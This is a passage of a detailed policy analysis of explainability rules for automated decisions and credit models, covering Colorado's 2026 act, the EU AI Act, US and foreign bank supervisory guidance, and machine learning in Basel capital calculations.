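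The replacement is much narrower. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the legislature dropped several requirements, including compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments, detailed consumer disclosures and a duty of reasonable care. It also removed the duty to state principal reasons. It kept the right to correct data, but replaced the appeal with an opportunity for "meaningful human review and reconsideration" only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a firm can now cite cost as a reason not to offer a review.

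### What the 2026 act requires

Colorado's law applies when an automated system "materially influences" a decision in one of seven areas, including lending, insurance, employment and housing. This means the system's output must affect the outcome and be more than a minor factor. Like the EU act, the law excludes fraud prevention. Its definition of an automated system is broader than the EU's, since it covers any technology that computes a score or recommendation from personal data to help make a decision about someone. This includes a lender's hand-made scorecard, unless the scorecard is only a spreadsheet that a person has to analyse.

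The firm must tell people in advance that it uses such a system, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the outcome is adverse, the firm has 30 days to send the consumer a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain the consumer's rights and how to request more information, including the system's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

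An adverse outcome can be a worse price or worse terms than similar customers get, if these are likely to materially limit the person's access to the service. A customer given a very low credit limit, like those who complained about the Apple Card, might therefore be entitled to a notice in Colorado, although US credit law doesn't require reasons in that situation.

Some firms receive special treatment that Holland & Knight (2026) describe as absent from or underdeveloped in the 2024 act. Insurers already subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms and outside data count as compliant for their insurance business. A lender that sends a federal adverse action notice need not send a second one if the federal notice also contains what Colorado requires.

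### How the draft rules restored principal reasons

The act left much of the detail to the attorney general, who heads the Colorado Department of Law. On 11 August 2026 the department published draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). The draft would restore a duty that the legislature had left out, requiring firms to state the principal reasons for an adverse outcome specifically and accurately. A firm that could not explain those reasons would not comply. US lenders have long had the same duty when they refuse credit, but the draft would extend it to landlords, employers and others.

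In some respects the draft would require firms to disclose more than a federal notice does. If a reason rested on an inference, the firm would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. In one example, an employer rejects a job applicant because of her socioeconomic status, which it inferred from her employment history and location. In another, a landlord doubles a tenant's deposit because a model scored his risk of damaging property at 82 out of 100. The landlord would have to disclose the score and say that it came from the tenant's rental history and credit score. Firms would also have to disclose any factor that led to automatic denial and, on request, name each source of data, including data brokers.

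The draft still let firms leave much unexplained. In its debt collection example, a bank refers a customer's card debt to collectors because of inferences from her location, credit score and payment history. The sample notice lists these three inputs but doesn't specify which mattered most or what about her location counted against her.

A firm could argue that the attorney general has no power to restore a duty the legislature removed. The department could answer that the act requires it to clarify the content of the notices so that consumers get "meaningful and understandable information". The second argument seems at least as good, because a notice that describes a system's role without giving reasons would be of little use to most people.

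The department revised the draft on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, welcomed some of the changes but complained that several provisions still went beyond the act. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the department had adopted final rules by 2 December. These expressly count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, which the August draft's definition did not. Banks must therefore consider how they use models on existing accounts as well as on applications.

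### When a firm may decline human review

The final rules also set out when a firm may decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS. The August draft shows how the department approached the question, though the October revision may have changed the details. It listed seven factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable:

- the type of review needed
- the size of the harm
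- whether the harm can be reversed
- the value of looking at the underlying evidence
- the firm's size and capacity
- the cost and technical feasibility of the review
- the availability of qualified reviewers

No single factor was decisive, and the firm had to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, the draft presumed a review was reasonable. The firm could then decline only by showing that it was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

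Two of the draft's examples show how much the reviews could differ. In the first, a property company refuses to renew a low-income tenant's lease because its model counted violations of the rental agreement. An investigation had cleared her of some of them, but the model had no record of this. Since she would lose her housing, the company would almost certainly have to review the case, and the reviewer would have to consider her evidence. In the second, a shop's system refuses a customer a store card at the checkout. The reviewer only has to confirm that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold.

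Under the act itself, the reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, and may not simply defer to it. So even without the draft's duty to state reasons, a firm that offers reviews must give its own staff some explanation of its model.

### The two laws compared

| | EU AI Act | Colorado's 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A significant decision based on a high-risk system; in finance, mainly credit scoring and life and health insurance | An adverse outcome that an automated system materially influenced, in any of seven areas |
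| Content | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The system's role and, on request, the data types and sources; the August draft added principal reasons |
| Who owes it | The deployer, if the person asks | The deployer, without being asked, within 30 days |
| Duty of the system's maker | Build a system that deployers can interpret | Give deployers the information they need for their notices |
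| Enforcement | National authorities, usually the financial supervisor for banks and insurers | The attorney general only |

For applicants, the most important difference is probably that Colorado's notice is automatic, while they must request an explanation under the AI Act. Someone who doesn't know that a model scored her is unlikely to ask for one. The AI Act reduces this problem by requiring deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or supports decisions about them.

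The AI Act regulates the model itself more than Colorado's act does. Colorado's act has no counterpart to Article 15's accuracy requirement, so a firm can comply with an inaccurate model as long as it gives the required notices. This also means that accuracy and transparency requirements can't conflict under Colorado's act. Under either law, as under the GDPR and US credit law, a firm loses accuracy only if it can't explain its most accurate model well enough.

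Enforcement is uncertain in both places. EU authorities can fine firms up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the main duties of providers and deployers. This fine does not apply to breaches of Article 86, so the penalty for refusing an explanation depends on national law. Someone who is refused an explanation can complain to the authority that supervises the firm.

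In Colorado she can't sue under the act. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a firm 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected, unless the firm acted knowingly or repeatedly. With the October draft, the department said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt. Crenshaw objected that this promise isn't binding and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The final rules came out about a month before the act takes effect, so many firms will probably rely on the promise in early 2027.

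## Bank supervisors and models that staff cannot explain

Credit and data protection laws entitle people to explanations of decisions about themselves. Bank supervisors also want explanations of models that aren't used to make decisions about customers, such as those that forecast a bank's loan losses or the cash it will need next month. Supervisors are responsible for keeping banks sound, and a bank that doesn't know why a model works cannot tell when the model will fail.

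### Why a good record is not enough

Suppose a bank has lent to 1,000 people, 800 of them financially sound and 200 struggling. In a typical year, 2% of the sound borrowers and 12% of the struggling ones default. The bank's model uses missed payments to distinguish the two groups, and its forecasts have been accurate for years. Then, in a recession, the government lets borrowers postpone their payments and forbids lenders to record these as missed. The model now classes all 1,000 borrowers as sound, so it predicts 20 defaults. If the two groups default at their usual rates once payments resume, there will be 40 defaults, 16 among the sound borrowers and 24 among the struggling ones.

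A bank that judges the model only by its results will discover the error when borrowers default, perhaps a year later. Someone who knows that the model depends on missed payments can see the problem on the day the government announces the pause. She could learn this from a global post hoc explanation, without an interpretable model, if the explanation faithfully showed how much the model relies on missed payments. She could also delete the missed payments from old files, rerun the model and see how far the forecast falls, but she would first have to think of testing that input.

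Supervisors have made similar points in papers that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues review. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, observed in 2024 that nobody can critically assess AI results they cannot understand, explain or reproduce. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) warned in 2025 that an insurer with an unexplained model might underprice risks without noticing, which would eventually hurt its profits and balance sheet.

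### The 2011 guidance

In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance on model risk, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The guidance did not mention explainability, but a bank could hardly follow it without being able to explain its models.

Validators had to assess whether a model was conceptually sound, which meant examining its theory, assumptions and data as well as its results. For the loss model above, a validator would have asked why missed payments should predict default, and when they would stop doing so. Developers had to document the model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked and what its limits were.

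The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that, as part of this, the business areas using a model were supposed to be able to question its assumptions when its output did not seem to make sense.

A bank can meet these expectations fairly easily with a points scorecard. With gradient-boosted trees, developers can document the data and training method, but they have no theory of why one of several hundred trees splits borrowers at a particular income. Training produced that split because it reduced error on past cases.

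A 2021 OCC booklet for examiners defined explainability as the extent to which bank staff reasonably understand an AI system's decision processes and outcomes. If a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the booklet required a judgment on whether the model was explainable enough for its particular use. Examiners were also meant to check whether the bank's risk ratings for its models reflected explainability.

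### What replaced it in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) records that the OCC withdrew, on the same day, its 2021 booklet and 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. These changes removed US examiners' most explicit test of whether a model is explainable enough.

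Conceptual soundness is still part of validation, but the agencies now accept that evaluating a model's theory may be impractical. They suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models. They do not define interpretability measures, but the phrase presumably includes post hoc methods such as SHAP, since a bank would have little need for such measures if people could read the model directly.

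Benchmarking is a weaker check because it does not explain the model. Suppose the bank compares its gradient-boosted trees with a generalised additive model, and the two give similar risks for 95% of borrowers. The validator can study the other 5% and may find a fault there. But if both models rely on missed payments, both will predict 20 defaults during the payment pause, and their agreement will falsely reassure her. Because the agencies wrote "or", a bank could follow the guidance on this point without explaining its model.

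The new guidance also relaxes the standard for documentation. Validators should still document a model's design and main assumptions, but the guidance omits the earlier standard that an outsider should be able to understand how the model operates. The guidance on effective challenge is almost unchanged.

How much checking a model needs now depends on its materiality, which combines its purpose with its exposure (how much the bank's decisions depend on its output). If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may do little more than list it, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material. Complexity counts separately, as part of a model's "inherent risk", so a neural network that scores a very small loan portfolio could go largely unexplained, while one that scores most of the bank's mortgages should get a rigorous review. A bank with an urgent business need may start using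 a model before validating it, if it gives closer attention to the model's limits in the meantime.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may still need it if they use many complex models or engage in activities outside traditional community banking.

### Guidance that examiners cannot enforce

The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with SR 26-2, but in a footnote they keep the power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't criticise a bank just because its staff can't explain its loss model. She would have to show that the bank was breaking a law or running its business unsafely as a result, which is much harder before the model has failed.

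This is a smaller formal change than it seems, because the footnote cites 2021 rules under which none of the agencies' guidance is binding. But the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, carried more weight than the word "guidance" suggests. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had classed SR 11-7 as a rule. The article also predicts that examiners will keep asking questions that the new guidance does not address.

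The change probably matters less for consumer loans. ECOA still requires a lender to give the principal reasons for each refusal, so a bank that validated its scoring model only by benchmarking would need some way to explain individual decisions. Customers have no comparable right to an explanation of a loss forecast. Supervisors, who are now pressing less, were the main outsiders pushing US banks to explain their loss-forecasting models.

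### Generative AI and the OCC's examiner framework

SR 26-2 covers ordinary statistical models and most machine learning, including gradient-boosted trees. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies excluded both because they consider them new and quickly changing. They say a bank's own risk management should determine what controls these systems need.

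The American Bankers Association, an industry group, welcomed the guidance, saying it made room for responsible innovation. The writer in American Banker agreed that the 2011 guidance did not fit large language models, but thought it was risky to stop applying it to them without a replacement. A second opinion article in American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, advised banks to build their controls "around the risk, not the footnote".

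Supervisors still asked about these systems. Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report, wrote that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raised AI in every routine examination, mainly to learn what banks were doing, and did not prescribe any practice. In the spring, an OCC risk report had listed "lack of explainability" among the problems of advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The agencies also promised a public request for information on banks' use of AI, but it was still only planned in July, when the consultancy Charles River Associates published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

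The OCC then acted alone. On 4 November, its Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), announced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence". This is the US government's new name for AI, although in most writing about AI the phrase means a system far more capable than people. In the framework, OCC (2026) explains that the term covers the technologies previously called artificial intelligence and their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and refers to an executive order published in October. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 already covers the rest.

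The framework has sixteen components, with titles such as "Data Governance", "Testing" and "Documentation & Auditability", but none has explainability in its title. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability as one of nine factors a bank could consider when it rates the risk of a particular use. Others include whether a decision can be reversed and how independently the system acts. The compliance component includes a warning that a system's complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain, and a reminder that the bank's legal duties stay the same.

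The OCC suggests rating risk by the possible consequences of a failure, not by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This is reasonable because an employee can correct a bad draft, while a mistake in the agent's rules, which anyone can read, could still send money to the wrong account before anyone notices.

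For high-risk uses, the OCC emphasizes controlling what a system can do more than understanding it. A bank could require human approval before the system acts, restrict its permissions, or test it more thoroughly. These controls suit language models, which can give different answers to the same question, so an explanation of one answer may not hold for the next. However, human approval is a weak control if the reviewer has no basis for disagreeing with the output. She can ask the model for an explanation, but the one it gives may not reflect how it reached its answer.

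Morrison Foerster points out that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. The OCC expects to update it regularly. The OCC wrote it for its own examiners, who supervise national banks and federal savings associations, so it does not govern how the Federal Reserve or the FDIC examines other banks.

### Rules in other countries

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority mentions explainability more directly in its principles, SS1/23, published in May 2023. It describes explainability as how well people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, and counts a lack of it as one thing that makes a model complex. A British bank that replaces a scorecard with a neural network should therefore generally expect a higher risk rating for the model and more frequent and intensive checks. The bank should also understand the model's merits and limitations and explain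 them to its users.

Canada's supervisor, OSFI, went further in the November 2023 draft of its guideline E-23. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, OSFI proposed that validators should make sure the relevant stakeholders could understand a model. The final guideline, published in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027 for insurers as well as banks.

Singapore's approach differs from SR 26-2 mainly in scope. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and AI agents. The US agencies excluded these systems from their guidance because they are new. The Singaporean authority included them even though it had reported a year earlier that there were few established methods for explaining generative models' outputs or assessing their fairness. Under its older AI principles, firms should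 also let customers ask about AI-driven decisions, appeal against them and request a review, whereas most guidance on model risk does not cover customers.

The insurance supervisors' paper, which the IAIS published in July 2025, has the most practical advice on what to do with a model that is hard to explain. Supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, above all where these have a material effect on customers or solvency. An insurer can meet this expectation in several ways:

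- use only simple, explainable systems
- keep a traditional model for the decisions and use a complex one to challenge and refine it
- use a complex model together with tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising their limits
- add safeguards such as stricter data management and human oversight, and document them, if the model still cannot be explained well enough

The second option could preserve much of a complex model's accuracy. Suppose an insurer prices motor policies with a generalised additive model, but gradient-boosted trees predict claims better for young drivers with powerful cars. The insurer can add a term for that combination to its pricing model and check whether it now predicts those drivers' claims as well as the trees do. Staff can still understand the model, and they have learned something about the risk. This works less well if the trees' advantage comes from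 hundreds of small interactions.

The IAIS also recommends matching the explanation to its audience, with more technical detail for auditors and supervisors than for policyholders. In one of its sample explanations, a customer learns that her premium depended 40% on her driving history, 30% on her vehicle type and 20% on her location. As with any SHAP result, a supervisor should ask whom the insurer compared her with.

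### Models from outside suppliers

When a bank cannot explain a model, the reason is often that it bought the model from another company. In the 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. The firms were judging themselves, so their actual understanding may be worse. But the survey covered AI of every kind, and partial understanding is much less worrying for an office assistant than for a credit model.

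Suppliers may refuse to disclose how they built or trained a model because they want to protect it from competitors. This makes independent validation difficult, and supervisors disagree about how banks should respond. The 2011 US guidance let banks rely more on benchmarking and sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and observing how the output responds). Japan's supervisor accepts that validation may have to use the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is the strictest and requires banks to treat a supplier's model as unfit for purpose if they do not fully understand it.

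Under SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies still expect a bank to learn about a purchased model's design, development data and performance, though they acknowledge that the bank may not receive the code or the method. The rule in the Emirates gives suppliers a stronger reason to disclose more, but only if the banks are important enough customers. A small bank might lose access to a good model. Read literally, the rule would also exclude nearly all large language models, because even their developers do not fully understand them.

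### When to accept a model that nobody can fully explain

Supervisors want the most thorough checks for the riskiest models, and complexity is one factor that raises a model's risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that a black-box model in an important role therefore faces the strictest demands for documentation, validation and challenge, although it is the least able to meet them. A bank that takes the rules literally may keep a less accurate model because it is easier to defend. Explainability was the AI issue that financial firms most often raised with their supervisors, according to a survey published in January 2025 by the consultancy EY and the Institute of International Finance, an industry association.

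A black box that sets the price of every mortgage needs more checking than one that sorts mail, so the irony does not make the rules wrong. But it shows how they can reduce accuracy without banning any model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that developers who justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones should do so across a variety of scenarios with substantially different inputs.

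They propose allowing some better-performing models that fall short of the explanation standard, provided the shortfall is limited. The decision on an exception would also depend on how risky the model's use is. The bank would have to test whether the model gives stable results, sometimes with outside testers, monitor its output continuously, and install "circuit breakers" that stop it automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions. Where a failure could seriously harm customers or the bank itself, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly. They suggest tighter limits for models that calculate a bank's required capital.

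The loss model at the start shows both a weakness and a merit of this proposal. Better performance on past data would not have protected the bank, because the model was accurate until the payment pause. A circuit breaker could have caught the problem even if nobody understood the model. If it had been set to stop the model whenever an input moved far outside its usual range, it would have done so when missed payments suddenly disappeared. A circuit breaker can't catch every failure, since the inputs may look normal while their relationship to default changes. An explanation gives the bank a chance to anticipate that kind of failure, but only if someone asks whether the relationship still holds.

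Supervisors also need staff who can judge the explanations they receive. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that this will be difficult, because even interpretable models can be hard to understand, and the methods for explaining black-box models are harder still. An examiner who cannot tell a faithful SHAP chart from a misleading one may approve a model because its documentation is long.

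## Machine learning in bank capital models

Examiners have to be especially careful with models that set a bank's own capital requirement, because the bank benefits if these models underestimate risk. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, introduced by the Basel II accord of 2004, banks with their supervisor's permission calculate how much capital they need from their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default (PD). Other banks use the standardised approach, in which regulators set the risk weights, partly according to outside credit ratings. Capital costs a bank more than debt, so a model that produces lower PDs saves it money at once, while the losses may take years to appear. *Return on Investment on AI* (Fraisse and Laporte, 2021) cites studies of German and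 American banks which suggest that banks might be able to manipulate their risk estimates to hold less capital.

Supervisors of bank capital have a reason to demand explanations that does not apply in consumer law. If a lender underestimates an applicant's risk when it grants a loan, it loses its own money, so it wants the estimate to be right. If it underestimates the same risk when it calculates its capital, it gains, and others may bear part of the loss if it fails. The bank therefore has little reason to question a low estimate, so the supervisor has to ask why it is low.

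### From a default probability to a capital requirement

For a loan to a company, the Basel formula is:

K = LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD ] × m

K is the capital required as a share of the loan, and LGD, or loss given default, is the share of the loan the bank loses if the borrower defaults. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R measures how strongly borrowers' finances move together, and m adjusts for the length of the loan. The whole N term is the default rate in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years.

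Suppose a bank has lent 100 million euros in equal amounts to 1,000 companies and estimates that each has a 2% probability of default. Without the discounts for small firms, the formula turns this 2% into a default rate of about 19% in the very bad year. Subtracting the 2% that the bank expects leaves 17%. If the bank loses 45% of each defaulted loan, its unexpected loss is 7.7% of the portfolio. The adjustment for a 2.5-year loan raises this to 9.2%, so the bank needs 9.2 million euros of capital. If it estimated the probability of default at 1%, it would need only 7.4 million.

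### What European supervisors require

The Basel Committee, which writes the international standards for banks, objected to opaque models in January 2001, when it was preparing to allow internal ratings. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it said that a "black box" which is "not well understood by bank personnel" gives no confidence in a bank's ratings or default estimates. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires these estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". It also requires a bank to complement its model with human judgement, which is difficult if staff don't know what the model already takes into account.

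Neither rule bans machine learning. In November 2021 the European Banking Authority (EBA) published its *Discussion Paper on Machine Learning for IRB Models* to find out how banks could use machine learning within the rules. It received only 14 responses, eight of them from associations. Its follow-up, *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), reports that banks generally agreed with the EBA's recommendations, which included avoiding unnecessary complexity. It also notes that banks use machine learning less for capital models than for lending decisions, partly because they doubt that it complies with the capital rules.

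The EBA also clarified how these rules apply to models that retrain themselves. If an update significantly changes the order in which a model ranks borrowers, the bank needs its supervisor's approval, and it may not split a large change into several small ones to avoid needing approval. But a bank may let a second model retrain freely if it uses that model only to challenge the approved one.

Duties towards customers can affect capital models indirectly. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties should not apply to capital models, but under the "use test" the internal ratings a bank uses to calculate capital must also play an essential role in its credit approvals. A bank that has to change its credit-scoring model to comply with the Act may therefore have to change its capital model too.

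The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, added a section on machine learning when it revised its guide to internal models in July 2025. The ECB (2025) expects machine learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. The bank therefore has to show that a simpler model would do worse. The guide describes how the ECB interprets existing law and adds no legal requirements. The consultancy Management Solutions reports in *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* that the ECB updated the guide again in June 2026 and kept its expectations on machine learning.

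### When the better estimate is counter-intuitive

In a 2024 report that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, the Dutch central bank and the Dutch markets authority described a conflict between accuracy and the "plausible and intuitive" test. An AI model can estimate credit risk better than a traditional model even when its result is not intuitive. A bank using such a model then has to choose between the more accurate estimate and one that satisfies the test.

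For example, a model might link very large cash reserves to a higher default rate than moderate reserves. A credit officer would expect the opposite, but managers who foresee trouble may hoard cash. If so, the pattern is real, and a bank that removes it will rank some failing companies as safe. Once someone offers this reason, the result looks fairly intuitive, so whether a result counts as intuitive depends partly on how hard the bank has looked for an explanation.

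People can invent a plausible reason for almost any pattern. If the data came from a few years of cheap credit, the link between cash and default might be a coincidence, and the story about worried managers would make the coincidence harder to notice. A bank should test the story, for instance by checking whether the companies' cash rose shortly before they defaulted. Because the bank has a motive to lower its capital requirements, it seems sensible for supervisors to demand more evidence for a surprising pattern that lowers capital than for one that raises it.

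It is unclear how strictly examiners have applied the test. Fraisse and Laporte read supervisors' confidential validation reports on French banks and found that examiners challenged models mostly on accuracy and stability, and much less on the economic meaning of the inputs. They concluded that a lack of explainability did not hinder approval. This is weak evidence about black-box models, because the banks built these models with logistic regression and expert judgement, so examiners could already see what each input did. In a later note, *Modèles internes des banques pour le calcul du capital réglementaire (IRB)*, Fraisse and Hurlin (2024) take nearly the opposite view, that the lack of interpretability does limit the use of machine learning to calculate capital.

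### A black box in an approved model

At least one large bank has obtained approval for a black-box component. In its *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo told the EBA that the bank's regulator had validated machine-learning components in its rating model for small businesses in 2021. The bank expected approval for its model for individual customers in 2022. Both models use XGBoost, a popular program for gradient-boosted trees.

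Intesa Sanpaolo uses the trees to rank borrowers by risk, but not to set the default probability for each group. Its staff chose the initial list of inputs, then removed those that contributed little to accuracy and applied interpretability methods to the result. The bank avoided unstructured data such as text. It also chose types of customer for whom analysts rarely override the model, so it matters less if analysts cannot follow every step.

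The bank asked the EBA to give due weight to better performance and not to require "redundant tests" of new algorithms. But it accepted that the final model should have a clear and intuitive meaning, whatever the technique. Another response to the EBA mentions firms that went further, including one that uses machine learning to assess the text of large companies' annual reports as part of rating them.

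### How much capital a bank could save

Two studies have estimated what banks would gain. In *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default*, Alonso and Carbó (2021) trained several models on about 60,000 loans from a large Spanish bank and used them to predict defaults on about 15,000 others. For the capital calculation, they compared XGBoost with Lasso, a form of logistic regression that drops or shrinks weak inputs.

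The researchers sorted the 15,000 loans by predicted risk into 50 groups of about 300. They then merged groups until borrowers within each group had similar risk and different groups had clearly different risk, as supervisors expect. This left six groups for Lasso and eight for XGBoost. With XGBoost, the bank would have needed 12.4% to 17% less capital, depending on the type of loan.

Fraisse and Laporte studied loans to companies by the six largest banking groups in France, using data on 229,657 firms. For each bank, they imitated the traditional model, a logistic regression with inputs chosen by experts, and trained the alternatives on data from 2009 to 2014. They tested all the models on data from 2015 and also applied the statistical tests that ECB inspectors use.

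The table gives averages across the six banks. The changes are in risk-weighted assets, and supervisors normally require capital equal to 8% of these assets. A change of −10 means that a bank with 100 million euros of loans has 10 million less in risk-weighted assets than under its traditional model, so it needs 0.8 million less capital.

| Model | AUC, 2009–2014 | AUC, 2015 | Average change, 2015 | Range across banks |
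|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional model | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.85 | 0.85 | +2 | −10 to +16 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.86 | 0.85 | −2 | −14 to +14 |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0 | −27 to +17 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.88 | 0.86 | +18 | −2 to +41 |
| Random forest | 0.97 | 0.87 | −5 | −34 to +13 |
| Standardised approach | 0.77 | 0.78 | +10 | −5 to +27 |

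Fraisse and Laporte conclude that neural networks give banks the strongest incentive to adopt AI, because they pass the inspectors' tests about as well as the traditional model and can reduce risk-weighted assets by 2 to 27 points. That range comes from the best of the three networks at each bank, and on average the networks saved almost nothing. Gradient-boosted trees, which reduced capital requirements in Spain, mostly increased them in France.

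### Better ranking or lower estimates?

A bank can save capital honestly by ranking its borrowers better, even if it predicts the same number of defaults. Suppose the bank with 1,000 borrowers at a 2% probability of default adopts a model that correctly divides them into 750 at 1% and 250 at 5%. It still expects 20 defaults a year, but its capital requirement falls from 9.2 to 8.5 million euros. The Basel formula is concave over this range, so each further increase in the probability of default adds less capital than the one before. Moving 750 borrowers down to 1% therefore saves more capital than moving 250 up to 5% adds.

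The bank could save about as much by leaving all 1,000 borrowers in one group and lowering its estimate of their default risk from 2% to 1.5%. It would then need slightly less than 8.5 million in capital. The only visible difference would be a forecast of 15 defaults instead of 20. A supervisor could not tell from one year's results which forecast was right, because a portfolio with a true default risk of 2% will often have 15 defaults by chance.

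Alonso and Carbó attribute the capital savings they found to better ranking of loans by risk. Lasso gave a disproportionate number of loans a default probability of around 1.5% and could not divide them further, while XGBoost separated the safer ones and matched observed default rates more closely. Fraisse and Hurlin also find that the few existing studies attribute any capital savings from machine learning mainly to better separation of risks. They add that nothing suggests traditional models overestimate risk, so a more accurate model need not reduce capital.

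The French results are less reassuring. At one bank, all three neural networks had an AUC of 0.83 in 2015, but relative to the traditional model, one left risk-weighted assets unchanged, another reduced them by 3 points and the third by 27. On 100 million euros of loans, the third network would have reduced required capital by about 2.2 million euros without ranking borrowers any better by this measure. Part of the difference may be legitimate, since the AUC counts every company equally regardless of loan size. Even so, a bank that can choose among several networks can easily reduce its capital by keeping the one with the lowest requirement.

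At one bank, the random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, cut risk-weighted assets by 34 points, more than any other model in the study. This saving was probably overstated. The model's AUC was 0.99 on the training data and 0.85 on new data, so it had largely memorised which companies defaulted. Fraisse and Laporte set each group's default probability from its past default rate in the same training data. A model that has memorised the defaulters will put them in the worst group and make the other groups look safer than they are, which can make the capital figure too low.

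This affects the safeguard that Intesa Sanpaolo and others rely on, which is to use machine learning only for ranking borrowers and to set default probabilities from long-run default rates. The safeguard prevents a black-box model from directly producing a low default probability, but it works only if the bank checks those rates on borrowers the model has not seen. The inspectors found the problem with the random forest by comparing its results in two periods, without any explanation of how the model worked.

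Fraisse and Hurlin warn that without precise technical rules, machine learning could make capital requirements vary more between banks, although recent reforms aim to reduce this variation. They would prefer banks to use interpretable machine-learning models, which they think can match black boxes in accuracy.

### Limiting the damage with a floor

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worry that banning black-box models from capital calculations would discourage banks from developing good models for managing risk. As a compromise, they suggest that supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk and exposure, or set an output floor, which is a minimum for a bank's capital requirement regardless of what its model calculates.

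The first option makes most sense for loans to consumers and small businesses. A bank with thousands of defaults a year will soon notice if its model predicts too few. A portfolio of large companies may have hardly any defaults for years, so the bank has little evidence of whether its model is accurate. One respondent told the EBA that machine learning models are also harder to train on such portfolios.

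Basel III already includes an output floor, which the EU is phasing in by 2030. Once it applies fully, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. Suppose a bank's only assets are 100 million euros of loans to unrated companies, which have a standardised risk weight of 100%. Under the standardised approach, it needs 8 million euros of capital. The bank's traditional model gives risk-weighted assets of 60 million, which would mean 4.8 million of capital, but the floor raises this to 5.8 million. If the bank switches to a neural network that gives 50 million, it still needs 5.8 million.

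The floor removes the bank's incentive to reduce its estimates any further, which an explanation cannot do. The supervisor therefore has less need to work out whether the network identified safer borrowers or merely produced lower risk estimates. The floor also limits the damage from errors that nobody has anticipated, and it doesn't require examiners who can judge a SHAP chart.

The Basel floor is a much poorer way of finding out that a model is wrong. Because of the use test, the bank in this example would also rely on its network when approving loans. If the network rates failing companies as safe, the bank will keep lending to them, and 5.8 million euros may not cover the losses. The floor also depends on a cruder measure of risk. In the French study, the standardised ratings had an AUC of only 0.78 on new data, lower than that of any of the models. And since the floor applies to the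 bank's total, a model that underestimates risk in one portfolio can go unnoticed if the bank's other models are conservative.

A floor is therefore a reasonable substitute for an explanation when the concern is the bank's motive to understate risk, but not when it is an honest mistake.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a stricter floor for complex models than the one in Basel III, but they don't name a figure. If the floor were 85%, the bank in the example would need 6.8 million euros of capital with its neural network and 5.8 million with its traditional model. If capital costs the bank 10 percentage points a year more than debt, using the network would cost an extra 100,000 euros a year. The bank would switch to the network only if it expected better lending decisions to earn more than that.

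## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

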